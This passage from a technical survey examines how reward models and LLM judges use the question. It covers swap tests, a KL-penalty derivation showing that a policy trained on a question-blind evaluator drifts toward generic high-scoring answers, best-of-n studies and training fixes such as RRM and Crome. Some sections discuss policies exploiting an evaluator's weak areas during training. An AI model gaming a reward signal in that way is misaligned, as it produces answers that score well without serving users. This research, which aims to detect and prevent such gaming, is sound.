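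The auditor uses 400 questions for the swap test, each with four related questions as substitutes. Another 300 pairs of questions test whether the evaluator responds to edits that should change the verdict, and 300 paraphrases test whether the verdict stays the same when a question is reworded. People who didn't help build the set provide the human results.

| Measure | Reference point | People | T | D |
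|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 66% (response-only model) | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the question hidden | 50% (guessing) | 68% | 74% | 67% |
| Flips on identical input | 0% (no noise) | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| Own-question win rate | 20% (chance) | 98% | 96% | 70% |
| Verdict-changing pairs, both right | 0% (question ignored) | 93% | 31% | 84% |
| Verdict-changing pairs, both wrong | 0% (question ignored) | 1% | 3% | 2% |
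| Flips after a paraphrase | Own noise floor | 6% | 5% | 8% |

T and D score almost equally well on ordinary pairs. T detects answers to other questions, but it rarely applies a deciding detail and keeps most of its accuracy when the question is hidden. Its low rate of unwanted flips isn't reassuring because it also makes few wanted flips, which puts it in the "few wanted flips, few unwanted flips" cell of the two-way table. D applies most of the deciding details and is only slightly more sensitive to paraphrases than T. About half of D's unwanted flips could be noise.

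**Best-of-8.** T's accuracy on the verdict-changing pairs is 64%, because it gets both verdicts right on 31% of pairs and one right on another 66%. It would therefore choose wrongly on about 7% of all requests ($0.20 \times 0.36$). D's accuracy is 91% (95% interval about 88% to 93%), so it would choose wrongly on about 1.8% of requests, which is within the limit.

D's weakness with off-topic answers matters little here, because only 8 of 1,600 sampled candidates are off topic. But a real choice is among eight candidates instead of two, which gives a bad answer more chances to win, so the company has people check 1,000 of D's choices. They find 17 that miss a deciding detail (1.7%, with an interval from 1.1% to 2.7%) and 2 that are off topic, and the company chooses D.

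For data filtering, the auditor finds the cut-off score that keeps 30% of the collection, pairs 400 good answers with related but wrong questions, and counts how many still pass, because the win rate doesn't show this.

T lets through 3 of the 400, or 0.75%, so mismatched answers would make up about 0.3% of the filtered data, and only 0.9% even at the upper end of the interval, 2.2%. D lets through 60, or 15%, so they would make up 6%.

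T may favour some kinds of question regardless of the answer, so people also rate 300 of the answers that each filter keeps and 300 random ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages are 3.9 for T, 3.6 for D and 3.2 for the random answers. The company chooses T, but T would also keep many answers that break an explicit requirement. When a question contains such a requirement, the company uses D to check the answers that T keeps and removes those that fail.

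## Whether the test results predict the quality of the resulting model

Test scores alone don't show how good the answers an evaluator chooses will be, so the company in the worked audit had people check those answers. Predicting their quality is harder still when a developer trains a policy on an evaluator's scores, because the policy changes in response to them. Some theory shows what to expect from an evaluator that ignores the question.

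### What a policy learns from a question-blind evaluator

Suppose that no part of the score depends on how well the answer fits the question, so $r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y)$. An unconstrained policy that maximized this score would give every question the same answer, the one with the largest $b(y)$. For example, it might answer a request for a Python function with a polished history essay.

Developers usually prevent this by penalising the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability after training. For each question, training tries to maximise

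$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

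The quantity to maximise then equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. For the question-blind evaluator, $e^{a(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels, which leaves

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{b(y)/\beta}.$$

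The trained policy's answers stay on topic because the starting model's answers were already on topic. The evaluator only raises or lowers the probability of each answer, by the same factor for every question.

That can still help at first. For example, one user wants to keep basil fresh this week, so the good answer is the glass of water. An imaginary starting model gives this user a garbled answer 60% of the time, the glass of water 30% and the freezer 10%. Another user wants basil for winter cooking, and the model gives this user a garbled answer 60% of the time, the glass of water 10% and the freezer 30%. It gives either user the essay on the history of basil one time in a million. For both users, the evaluator scores the garbled answer 0, the glass of water 2, the freezer 3 and the essay 8. The table shows how often the best policy gives each answer, in percent, as the penalty weakens.

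| Penalty $\beta$ | Fresh: garbled | Fresh: glass of water | Fresh: freezer | Fresh: essay | Winter: freezer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 32 | 44 | 24 | 0 | 61 |
| 1 | 12 | 46 | 42 | 0.1 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 61 | 13 | 89 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the two users are equally common, the share of good answers rises from 30% to 64% at $\beta = 1$, because the evaluator correctly gives garbled text low scores. The share then falls to 57% as the freezer replaces the glass of water, and to zero when the essay replaces both. Throughout, the odds of the glass of water over the freezer are nine times as high for the first user as for the second, as in the starting model, so training with this evaluator can't teach the policy anything new about which answer suits which user.

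If the score also includes a large bonus for attempting the right task, as it did for the imaginary evaluator that passed the swap test, the policy stops producing the essay. But at $\beta = 0.25$ it still gives the first user the freezer answer 95% of the time. A good result on a swap test therefore predicts that the policy will stay on topic. Results on verdict-changing pairs are evidence about whether it will learn to apply details.

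Real training stops well short of these optimal policies. Malik and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 in their reinforcement learning runs. At the exact optimum, a one-point difference in score would change the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The damage a question-blind evaluator does therefore depends on how long training runs and how quickly the policy moves, and an audit of the evaluator doesn't measure either.

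Best-of-n is safer in one respect, because it can only choose among answers that the policy has written. With 16 samples, the chance that the essay appears is at most 16 in a million. This helps explain why, in Xu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, roughly three quarters of the benefit of selection remained when the question was removed.

### Uses that a shared score shift affects

The term $a(x)$ cancelled in the derivation but doesn't cancel in every use of an evaluator. The table adds the result for reinforcement learning to a list by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski.

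| Use of the scores | Effect of adding a constant to every score under one question |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers to one question | None |
| Best-of-n | None |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | None on the best policy |
| Comparing policies' average scores on the same questions | None, because every average shifts equally |
| Keeping the top 30% of answers to many questions | Changes which answers stay |
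| Accepting every answer above a fixed score | Changes which answers pass, and how many |

For example, suppose two answers to one question score 1 and 3, and two answers to another score 2 and 4. A filter that keeps the top half of the four selects the better answer to each question. If both scores for the first question rise by 5, the filter keeps both answers to that question and neither answer to the second, although the order within each question hasn't changed.

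Fixed cut-offs also transfer poorly between datasets. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. These cut-offs kept 26% to 35% of the answers in the other half, but five of the six kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

### Selecting data across questions

*Poolwise* measures this kind of selection directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 HelpSteer questions with four answers each, kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores, and averaged the helpfulness ratings, from 0 to 4, that people had given those answers. The average was 2.83 for random selection, 3.20 to 3.33 for selection by the six reward models, and 3.73 for selection by the human ratings themselves.

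Misranking answers to the same question caused almost none of the shortfall. If each model had kept its own ranking within every question but taken the ideal number of answers from each question, it would have come within 0.06 points of the maximum. This calculation relies on hindsight, since it uses the human ratings to decide how many answers to take. Still, it suggests that a model that is poor at choosing between two answers to one question can select data nearly as well as a model that is good at it.

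A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on the same HelpSteer ratings, with and without a loss term that taught them each question's average rating. The models without this term ranked answers to the same question slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers they selected across questions had a lower average rating (3.23 against 3.35).

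The mismatch penalty doesn't reliably predict how well an evaluator selects answers either. In a panel of nine evaluators, the one with the largest penalty and the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy each selected answers rated 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best evaluator's. These losses are modest compared with the 0.37 to 0.50 points that the six main reward models gained over random selection.

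Across those six models, penalty and selected quality do roughly rise together:

| Reward model | Penalty for a random wrong question (HelpSteer) | Average rating of selected answers | Documented training on HelpSteer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.95 | 3.33 | Yes |
| DPA Mistral 7B | 3.57 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 3.45 | 3.27 | Possibly |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 3.05 | 3.24 | No |
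| URM 8B | 2.63 | 3.28 | No |
| Tulu-3 8B | 1.19 | 3.20 | No |

The rank correlation is 0.83, but this is weak evidence that the test results predict the quality of the resulting model. The top two models were both trained on HelpSteer ratings, so they may select well because they learned how this dataset's raters judge. Among the other four, Tulu-3 is last on both measures and the rest show no clear pattern. The results best support treating a very small penalty as a warning that the resulting model may be poor, and giving little weight to differences between large penalties.

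A preliminary fine-tuning comparison did not show the expected improvement in the policy from better-rated training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training pool twice, once by the original scores and once by those scores minus each question's average. The two filtered sets shared a little under half of their answers. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on each set with DPO. Judges preferred the trained policies to the starting model in only 50% to 51% of comparisons, and preferred neither trained policy to the other.

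This result doesn't show that the choice of filter is unimportant. Neither training set produced a detectable improvement over the starting model, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between the two. The judges were also very unstable. In one version of the experiment, they gave the same verdict in both answer orders on at most 27% of questions. Random choice would give 50%, so they were mostly choosing by position. The researchers say that the comparison establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. Both filters also ranked the answers to each question identically, so the experiment didn't test sensitivity to the question's details.

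### A good correlation and a poor best-of-4

When a developer chooses among answers to one question, agreement about which *questions* get good answers no longer helps. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much such agreement can distort an ordinary accuracy check.

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models, and had GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with stored reference scores, which many developers would consider adequate. The measure of success was recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge achieves:

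$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choices} - \text{quality of random choices}}{\text{quality of the best choices} - \text{quality of random choices}}.$$

The judge recovered only 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

The correlation was as high as 0.47 mainly because the judge and the reference agreed on which prompts had good answers overall. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After Landesberg removed these differences, the correlation was 0.27. These figures imply that differences between answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge can produce the rest by giving higher scores to answers to easy prompts, which requires reading the question but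 doesn't help it choose an answer.

Ties made things worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate best-of-2 test, asking it to compare answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the number of tokens used, direct comparison did worse than scoring.

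Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation, which is the usual measure, ranks these judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. On this sample, a developer using the overall correlation would have chosen the right judge but overestimated how well it would select responses.

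The gap can be much larger when all the candidates come from one policy, as they do in most best-of-n systems. In a pilot with 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%. The sample is tiny, but the result is a good reason to audit an evaluator on the policy's own answers. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test raised the correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing similar answers.

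Landesberg's experiments show that an evaluator's overall agreement with reference scores can be a poor guide to its choices. The experiments didn't involve hiding or changing questions, or training policies, but the same caution applies to a mismatch penalty that averages over easy substitutes.

### Revising answers on a blind judge's advice

Kumar and two colleagues, all at the company Hosho, reported more direct evidence about missing questions in October 2026. They tested what happens when a model revises its answers on the advice of a judge that hasn't seen the task. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as length limits or required keywords. Two open models wrote 1,080 answers, with 1,664 constraints to meet in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the faults in each answer, the model that wrote the answer revised it, and the program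 checked the constraints again.

The model could always see the instruction; only the judge could not. The researchers compared this setup with three alternatives: a judge that saw the task, an order to revise with no other feedback, and an exact list of failures from the program. They also ran versions of the experiment on HaluEval QA and the GSM8K word problems. On HaluEval QA, the uninformed judge saw the question but lacked the background knowledge needed to check the answer. The table gives the percentage of constraints met or answers correct after one round.

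| Advice to the model | IFEval | HaluEval QA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Faults from the uninformed judge | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Faults from the informed judge | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Only an order to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Exact list of failures | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the uninformed judge's advice was worse than no advice. The model fixed about as many constraints as it did when told only to revise (90 against 98), but it broke 331 instead of 56. In 185 of those cases, the judge had complained about a constraint that the answer already met. For example, a judge that can't see that the prompt asked for lowercase would probably report the missing capitals as a fault. The other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else.

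Further rounds lowered the share of constraints met even more. On a subset of 300 answers, it fell from 85% to 73% after the first round, 71% after the second and 68% after the third. Acting only on the judge's most serious criticism reduced the first-round loss from 10 points to 4.

In one variant of the experiment, the judge resembled the evaluator that recognises the task but misses the details. The researchers showed the judge what the user wanted, but removed every requirement about format, length, case, keywords and structure. After one round, the share of constraints met fell by 8 points, compared with 12 when the judge saw only the answer. Showing the judge the topic prevented only about a third of the drop, although that comparison is very uncertain.

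The other two columns don't support a general rule that uninformed advice is worse than none. On HaluEval QA, uninformed advice lowered the score about as much as the bare order to revise. On GSM8K, the bare order was by far the worst option, because the model changed many solutions that were already right. Even advice from the informed Gemini judge left the GSM8K score slightly below its starting point. When Kumar and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead, uninformed advice again lowered all three scores and informed advice raised all three.

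In this experiment, a model revised its answers using written advice, without any training. The judges couldn't see the task, whereas an audit is meant to find evaluators that can see it but make little use of it. Such evaluators might still notice the most obvious constraints. The experiment therefore shows how an evaluator can make answers worse, but gives little idea of how much harm to expect from a given test score.

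### Evaluator benchmarks and trained policies

Researchers have studied more thoroughly whether ordinary benchmark scores predict the quality of trained policies, and the results are mixed. Malik and colleagues found a high correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results, but it did not hold when they used the reward models for training. They took a policy that averaged 54.1 over nine tasks and trained it separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO).

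Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced little or no improvement. The drop depends on the pairing of policy and evaluator, so no test of the evaluator alone, including a test of whether the evaluator uses the question, could predict it.

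The Focus part of RewardBench 2, which tests question use by including rejected answers that respond to altered questions, had a weaker correlation with best-of-16 results than most other parts. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the tasks they used to measure the selected answers requires the skill that Focus tests. This is plausible, because a policy's answers to a mathematics problem are rarely answers to a different problem. If they are right, a policy could get worse at applying the details of a request while its average score on standard tasks stays the same.

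*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured policies by human votes instead. Nine reward models each labelled answers to the same 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each set of labels to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting policies and three untrained models. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below their starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

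The best predictor of a policy's rating was its reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of answers that people had compared, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models barely predicted the rating, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it among these nine strong reward models. The prediction improved when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. If they are right, a weakness in how a reward model uses the question could matter more than its effect on average accuracy suggests. But they compared a dozen metrics in a dozen domains using only nine policies, so the best correlations are probably too high.

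Two newer benchmarks come closer to testing whether the verdict depends on the right information. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences. The rank correlation between its scores and the results of best-of-n and PPO was 0.26 and 0.37 respectively, which is low but better than the 0.03 to 0.14 of two other personalised benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts. The accuracy of the verdicts alone predicted the quality of trained policies only weakly, while a score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. An evaluator that reaches the right verdict without using the question is also right for the wrong reason, so the *R-Align* result gives some indirect support to audits of question use.

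Accuracy isn't the only property that matters for training. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues, which found that the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's answers to one prompt also affects the result. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each answer, which sets its probability relative to the others. The reward's push on that number is

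$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big[r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score for the question. If all its answers score the same, the push is zero and the reward teaches nothing.

A large mismatch penalty doesn't guarantee such variance, because a bonus shared by all on-topic answers cancels in the brackets along with $a(x)$. An evaluator that ignores the question can still give on-topic answers widely varying scores, and it will then quickly train the policy towards answers that aren't tailored to the question.

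None of these studies compared its evaluators' sensitivity to the question with the quality of the resulting policies, and a targeted search found no study that did. The published results are hard to combine to make this comparison because the studies tested few of the same evaluators. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models for training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the swap test on the same version of only one of these, ArmoRM, and on later versions of two others.

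A direct study would need more evaluators than Frick and colleagues had. With nine policies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, and with 17 it has to exceed about 0.48. The study would also need to test the policies on requests where a detail decides the best answer, since average scores could miss the effect. Until someone runs it, a developer would have to test the policy itself to find out whether it has stopped applying such details. For example, the developer could give the policy both versions of each question where the edit changes the verdict, before and after training, and have people check the answers.

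## Training evaluators to use the question

Several groups have tested whether using the question leads to better policies by training two evaluators from the same base model and comparing the resulting policies. One evaluator is trained in the ordinary way, and the other with a method meant to make it depend more on the question. This is a more direct test than comparing existing evaluators, which can't settle the matter because they differ in many other ways. These experiments are the closest thing to causal evidence, but each method also changes something else, such as the amount of training data, the preference for long answers, or how freely the model can fit accidental patterns.

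### Adding answers from other questions

In ordinary preference data, both answers in a pair are on topic, so the model never learns what an answer is worth under a different question. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, gave each question extra answers taken from other questions and labelled the new pairs by rule:

- If both answers belong to the question, the original preference stands.
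- If only one belongs to it, that answer wins.
- If neither belongs to it, the pair is a tie.

Suppose people preferred standing cut basil in a glass of water to putting it in the fridge, and preferred blotting a wine stain to scrubbing it. The rule turns these two preferences into twelve labels:

| Pair of answers | Winner for "How do I keep cut basil fresh?" | Winner for "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" |
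|---|---|---|
| Glass of water, fridge | Glass of water | Tie |
| Glass of water, blot | Glass of water | Blot |
| Glass of water, scrub | Glass of water | Scrub |
| Fridge, blot | Fridge | Blot |
| Fridge, scrub | Fridge | Scrub |
| Blot, scrub | Tie | Blot |

In the four middle rows, the same two answers appear under both questions with opposite winners, so a model that ignores the question can't do better than chance on those rows. The ties discourage the model from preferring one answer over the other when neither is relevant. For a tie, the loss is lowest (0.69) when the gap is zero, and it rises to 1.13 when the gap is 2 in either direction.

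The rule assumes that a rejected answer is still an acceptable reply to its own question. That is doubtful for safety data, where the rejected answer may contain harmful instructions. A generic refusal written for another harmful request may also be a good reply, but the rule ranks it lower.

A more basic problem is that an evaluator can fit all twelve labels while using very little of the question. Consider

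$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ attempts the task in } x\,]\cdot\big(m + g(y)\big),$$

where $m$ is a large bonus and $g(y)$ depends only on the answer. Every off-topic answer scores zero, which produces the ties and the reversals. If $g$ happens to favour the preferred answer in the two original pairs, the evaluator gets those right too. But it still chooses between two on-topic answers by $g$ alone, and $g$ could be as crude as length. Liu and colleagues offer a short proof that training on their pairs removes the influence of features that depend only on the answers. This evaluator fits all the added labels and keeps that influence.

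Like the similar evaluator described earlier, this one would pass a swap test. Its prompt-free gap would also be zero if the auditor calculated it using unrelated questions, because both answers would score zero. Edits to the question that should change the verdict would expose it. An auditor should therefore be wary of using random swaps to check an evaluator trained on them.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and, for each question, borrowed answers from two random examples. This gives 14 new comparisons per original pair, of which 8 have one on-topic answer and 6 are ties. They expected most of these to be too easy, so they ran an ordinarily trained model on a random half and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final set had 2.4 million examples, so the ordinary model was off by that much on roughly a third of the new comparisons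 it judged. Some of those errors may only be preferences between two off-topic answers, which matter less than preferring an off-topic answer to an on-topic one.

The evaluator, a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, reads both answers and names the better one. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain was on Chat Hard, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Most Chat Hard items come from LLMBar. They include the Neighbor items, whose wrong answers are off topic, so training on mismatches should help there.

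The researchers then trained policies with DPO, using each evaluator to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a policy's answers to GPT-4's, and its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. MT-Bench rates two-turn conversations out of 10. ODIN, the comparison method in the second row, separates length from quality in the reward but does not address whether the evaluator uses the question.

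| Evaluator used for DPO | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.5 | 41.1 | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3 | 37.1 | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7 | 43.2 | 8.44 | 1,722 |
| RRM | 52.5 | 43.3 | 8.31 | 1,723 |

ODIN achieves 78% of RRM's length-controlled gain, and its gain on MT-Bench is slightly larger than RRM's. Much of RRM's improvement could therefore come from a weaker preference for length. The borrowed answers would reduce that preference even if the model learned nothing about questions, because preferred answers now also appear as rejected ones. In the original data, the preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time, and the added pairs brought that share closer to half.

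Length probably isn't the whole explanation. In best-of-64 selection, RRM raised the raw win rate from 57.6% to 63.0% while the chosen answers shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. Liu and colleagues also planted a stock opening phrase in 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. Best-of-n selection then chose answers containing that phrase less often with RRM than with the ordinary model. This is good evidence that RRM weakens answer-only preferences other than length, but it doesn't test whether the evaluator applies what the question asks for.

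### Editing answers and adding unrelated questions

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) present a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites good answers to make one quality worse and bad answers to make one quality better. By learning to prefer the better version of each answer, the evaluator learns which changes matter, but the question stays the same.

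Crome changes the question only in its "neutral" pairs, which put two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie. With $\Delta$ for the reward gap, the total loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preference pairs}} \log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

and the researchers set $\lambda = 1$. Like RRM, they kept mainly the new pairs that an ordinary model got wrong or was unsure about.

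On RewardBench, the Gemma 2 evaluator that reads both answers scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome, averaged over three runs. Data volume doesn't explain Crome's lead over RRM, since RRM with 50% more data still scored 82.6% and Crome with a third less scored 86.0%. The language model that wrote Crome's edits scored 85.0% when used as the evaluator, so Crome isn't simply copying that model.

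Length bias is harder to rule out. On items where the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, ordinary training scored 63.5%, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. One published example suggests why Crome scored highest. In it, the language model improved the same answer twice, once by expanding it for accuracy and once by making it more concise, so both a longer and a shorter version ranked above the original.

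Srivastava and colleagues ran an ablation that kept the answer edits and varied only the kind of tie, which helps separate the effect of the unrelated questions from that of everything else. The table shows the difference from RRM in percentage points.

| Pairs labelled as ties | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Two answers under an unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
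| An answer and its paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| The preferred answer and the rejected one rewritten to match its content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |

All three kinds of tie push the evaluator towards equal scores, so a general smoothing effect should appear in all of them. Only ties under unrelated questions closed the deficit on Chat Hard, by 7.7 points, which is far more than the roughly 0.4 points by which Crome's Chat Hard score varied between runs. This is the clearest sign in these studies that changing the question in the training data has an effect that other extra data does not.

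But the benefit is narrow. Those ties changed the Chat, Safety and Reasoning scores by 0.3 points or less, and they gave the smallest gain of the four on reWordBench. The ablation covers only evaluator benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much the unrelated questions contributed to Crome's policies.

### From random mismatches to small details

Srivastava and colleagues also report scores on RewardBench 2, which come close to measuring sensitivity to the question before and after training.

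| Part of RewardBench 2 | Ordinary (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (wrong answers reply to altered questions) | 58.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Precise instructions (one answer meets a constraint) | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| Factuality | 58.7 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Safety | 54.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 |

Both methods gained more than 15 points on Focus, but neither clearly improved on precise instructions. The precise-instructions part has only 160 items, of which the three evaluators got 54, 60 and 51 right. This sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and a model may detect a constraint but be unable to check whether an answer meets it. Still, we would expect this contrast if training on random mismatches mainly teaches an evaluator to detect whether an answer attempts the right task.

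Evaluators might learn more from harder mismatches. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier method, Contrast Instructions, that replaces a question or answer with a similar one instead of a random one. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on their context reversals and report that it followed context better than GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on the datasets they tested. This shows that an evaluator can learn to follow context when the training data require it, although the test pairs resembled the training pairs.

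Reversed pairs can also introduce shortcuts. The length requests that Mao and colleagues added always favoured the originally rejected answer, so in the new pairs the answers alone strongly predicted which one was preferred. Their small model learned that pattern instead of the request. Balancing the reversals in both directions, as an audit set should, would remove at least that shortcut.

### Prioritising pairs the answers don't already decide

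Mao and colleagues leave the questions, answers and labels unchanged but change which pairs the model learns from first. For each pair they draw during training, they calculate the prompt-free gap, the part of the reward gap that stays the same across questions. If this gap strongly favours the preferred answer, they return the pair to the pool. If it is small or negative, they train the model on the pair. A moving threshold separates the two groups, and a pair can return to the pool only a limited number of times.

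The reasoning is that training on a pair with a large prompt-free gap can lower the loss by strengthening a preference unrelated to the question. Training on a pair with a negative gap counteracts an existing bias, whichever part of the score it changes.

With 300,000 training pairs and Llama 3 8B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench was 72% for ordinary training, 77% for RRM and 82% for this method. The three ranked the same with a Mistral model, at 66%, 70% and 75%. The researchers also trained evaluators on the SHP preference data and used them to select answers or train policies. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, with the length-controlled rate first and the raw rate second.

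| Use of the evaluator | Ordinary training | RRM | Small gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 33.2 / 42.5 | 35.3 / 38.4 | 38.5 / 45.0 |
| Best-of-32 | 35.8 / 45.1 | 41.1 / 44.9 | 44.7 / 48.3 |
| DPO | 30.5 / 38.8 | 39.5 / 40.9 | 40.6 / 42.3 |

The new method raised both win rates in every setting, by 2.5 to 3.5 points on the raw measure. The standard deviation between runs was mostly between 1 and 2 points. The method adds no data, so a larger dataset can't explain the gains.

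Two other explanations remain. The method may correct a length bias, since it favours pairs that go against what the answers alone suggest. It may also work simply by concentrating on difficult pairs. Mao and colleagues describe that simpler strategy, which prioritises pairs with a small *total* reward gap, but they compare their method only with ordinary training and RRM. Testing against the simpler strategy matters because the two converge as the original question's weight in the average approaches 1.

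The researchers tracked both parts of the gap during their toy training runs. With their method, the pairs clustered where the prompt-related part was positive and the prompt-free part was near zero. This confirms that the method changes the quantity it targets. But the researchers also used that quantity to choose the training pairs, so a separate test, such as prompt edits that should change the verdict, would be more convincing.

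They suggest that RRM does worse than their method because RRM's artificial mismatches interfere with real preferences. The drop in the Reasoning score that Liu and colleagues found fits this. But RRM usually raised that score in later experiments by Mao and colleagues and by Srivastava and colleagues, so any interference must depend on the data or the model.

### Rewarding attention to the context

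Dou and colleagues, who found that masking most of a conversation barely lowered accuracy, tried to correct this through the model's attention. In their method, AttnRM, a language model first marks the segments of the context that matter for judging the answer. Training then maximises

$$\log\sigma(\Delta) + \beta\,\bar Z - \gamma\,\bar J.$$

$\bar Z$ is the average attention score the final token gives to the marked segments, and $\bar J$ measures how unevenly it spreads that attention. Both are averaged over the two answers. The second term stops the model from raising $\bar Z$ by concentrating its attention on a few words. The formula uses raw attention scores, before they are converted into shares, so $\bar Z$ can rise without the segments' share of attention rising as much.

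The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF and tested it on four sets of preferences from other sources. Average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. They also trained policies with PPO and compared them with policies trained on an ordinary reward model. The AttnRM policies won 36% of comparisons and lost 20% on harmlessness, 38% and 22% on helpfulness, and 62% and 29% on summarisation. The rest were ties. The large lead on summarisation is encouraging, because a summary can't be judged without the text it summarises.

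WARM, which combines several reward models, is a useful comparison because it makes the reward more robust without targeting the context. It raised average accuracy to 60.1%, a gain about two thirds the size of AttnRM's. AttnRM's lead on summarisation also shrank to 47% against 42% when the opponent was a WARM policy. General regularisation could therefore account for a good part of AttnRM's improvement.

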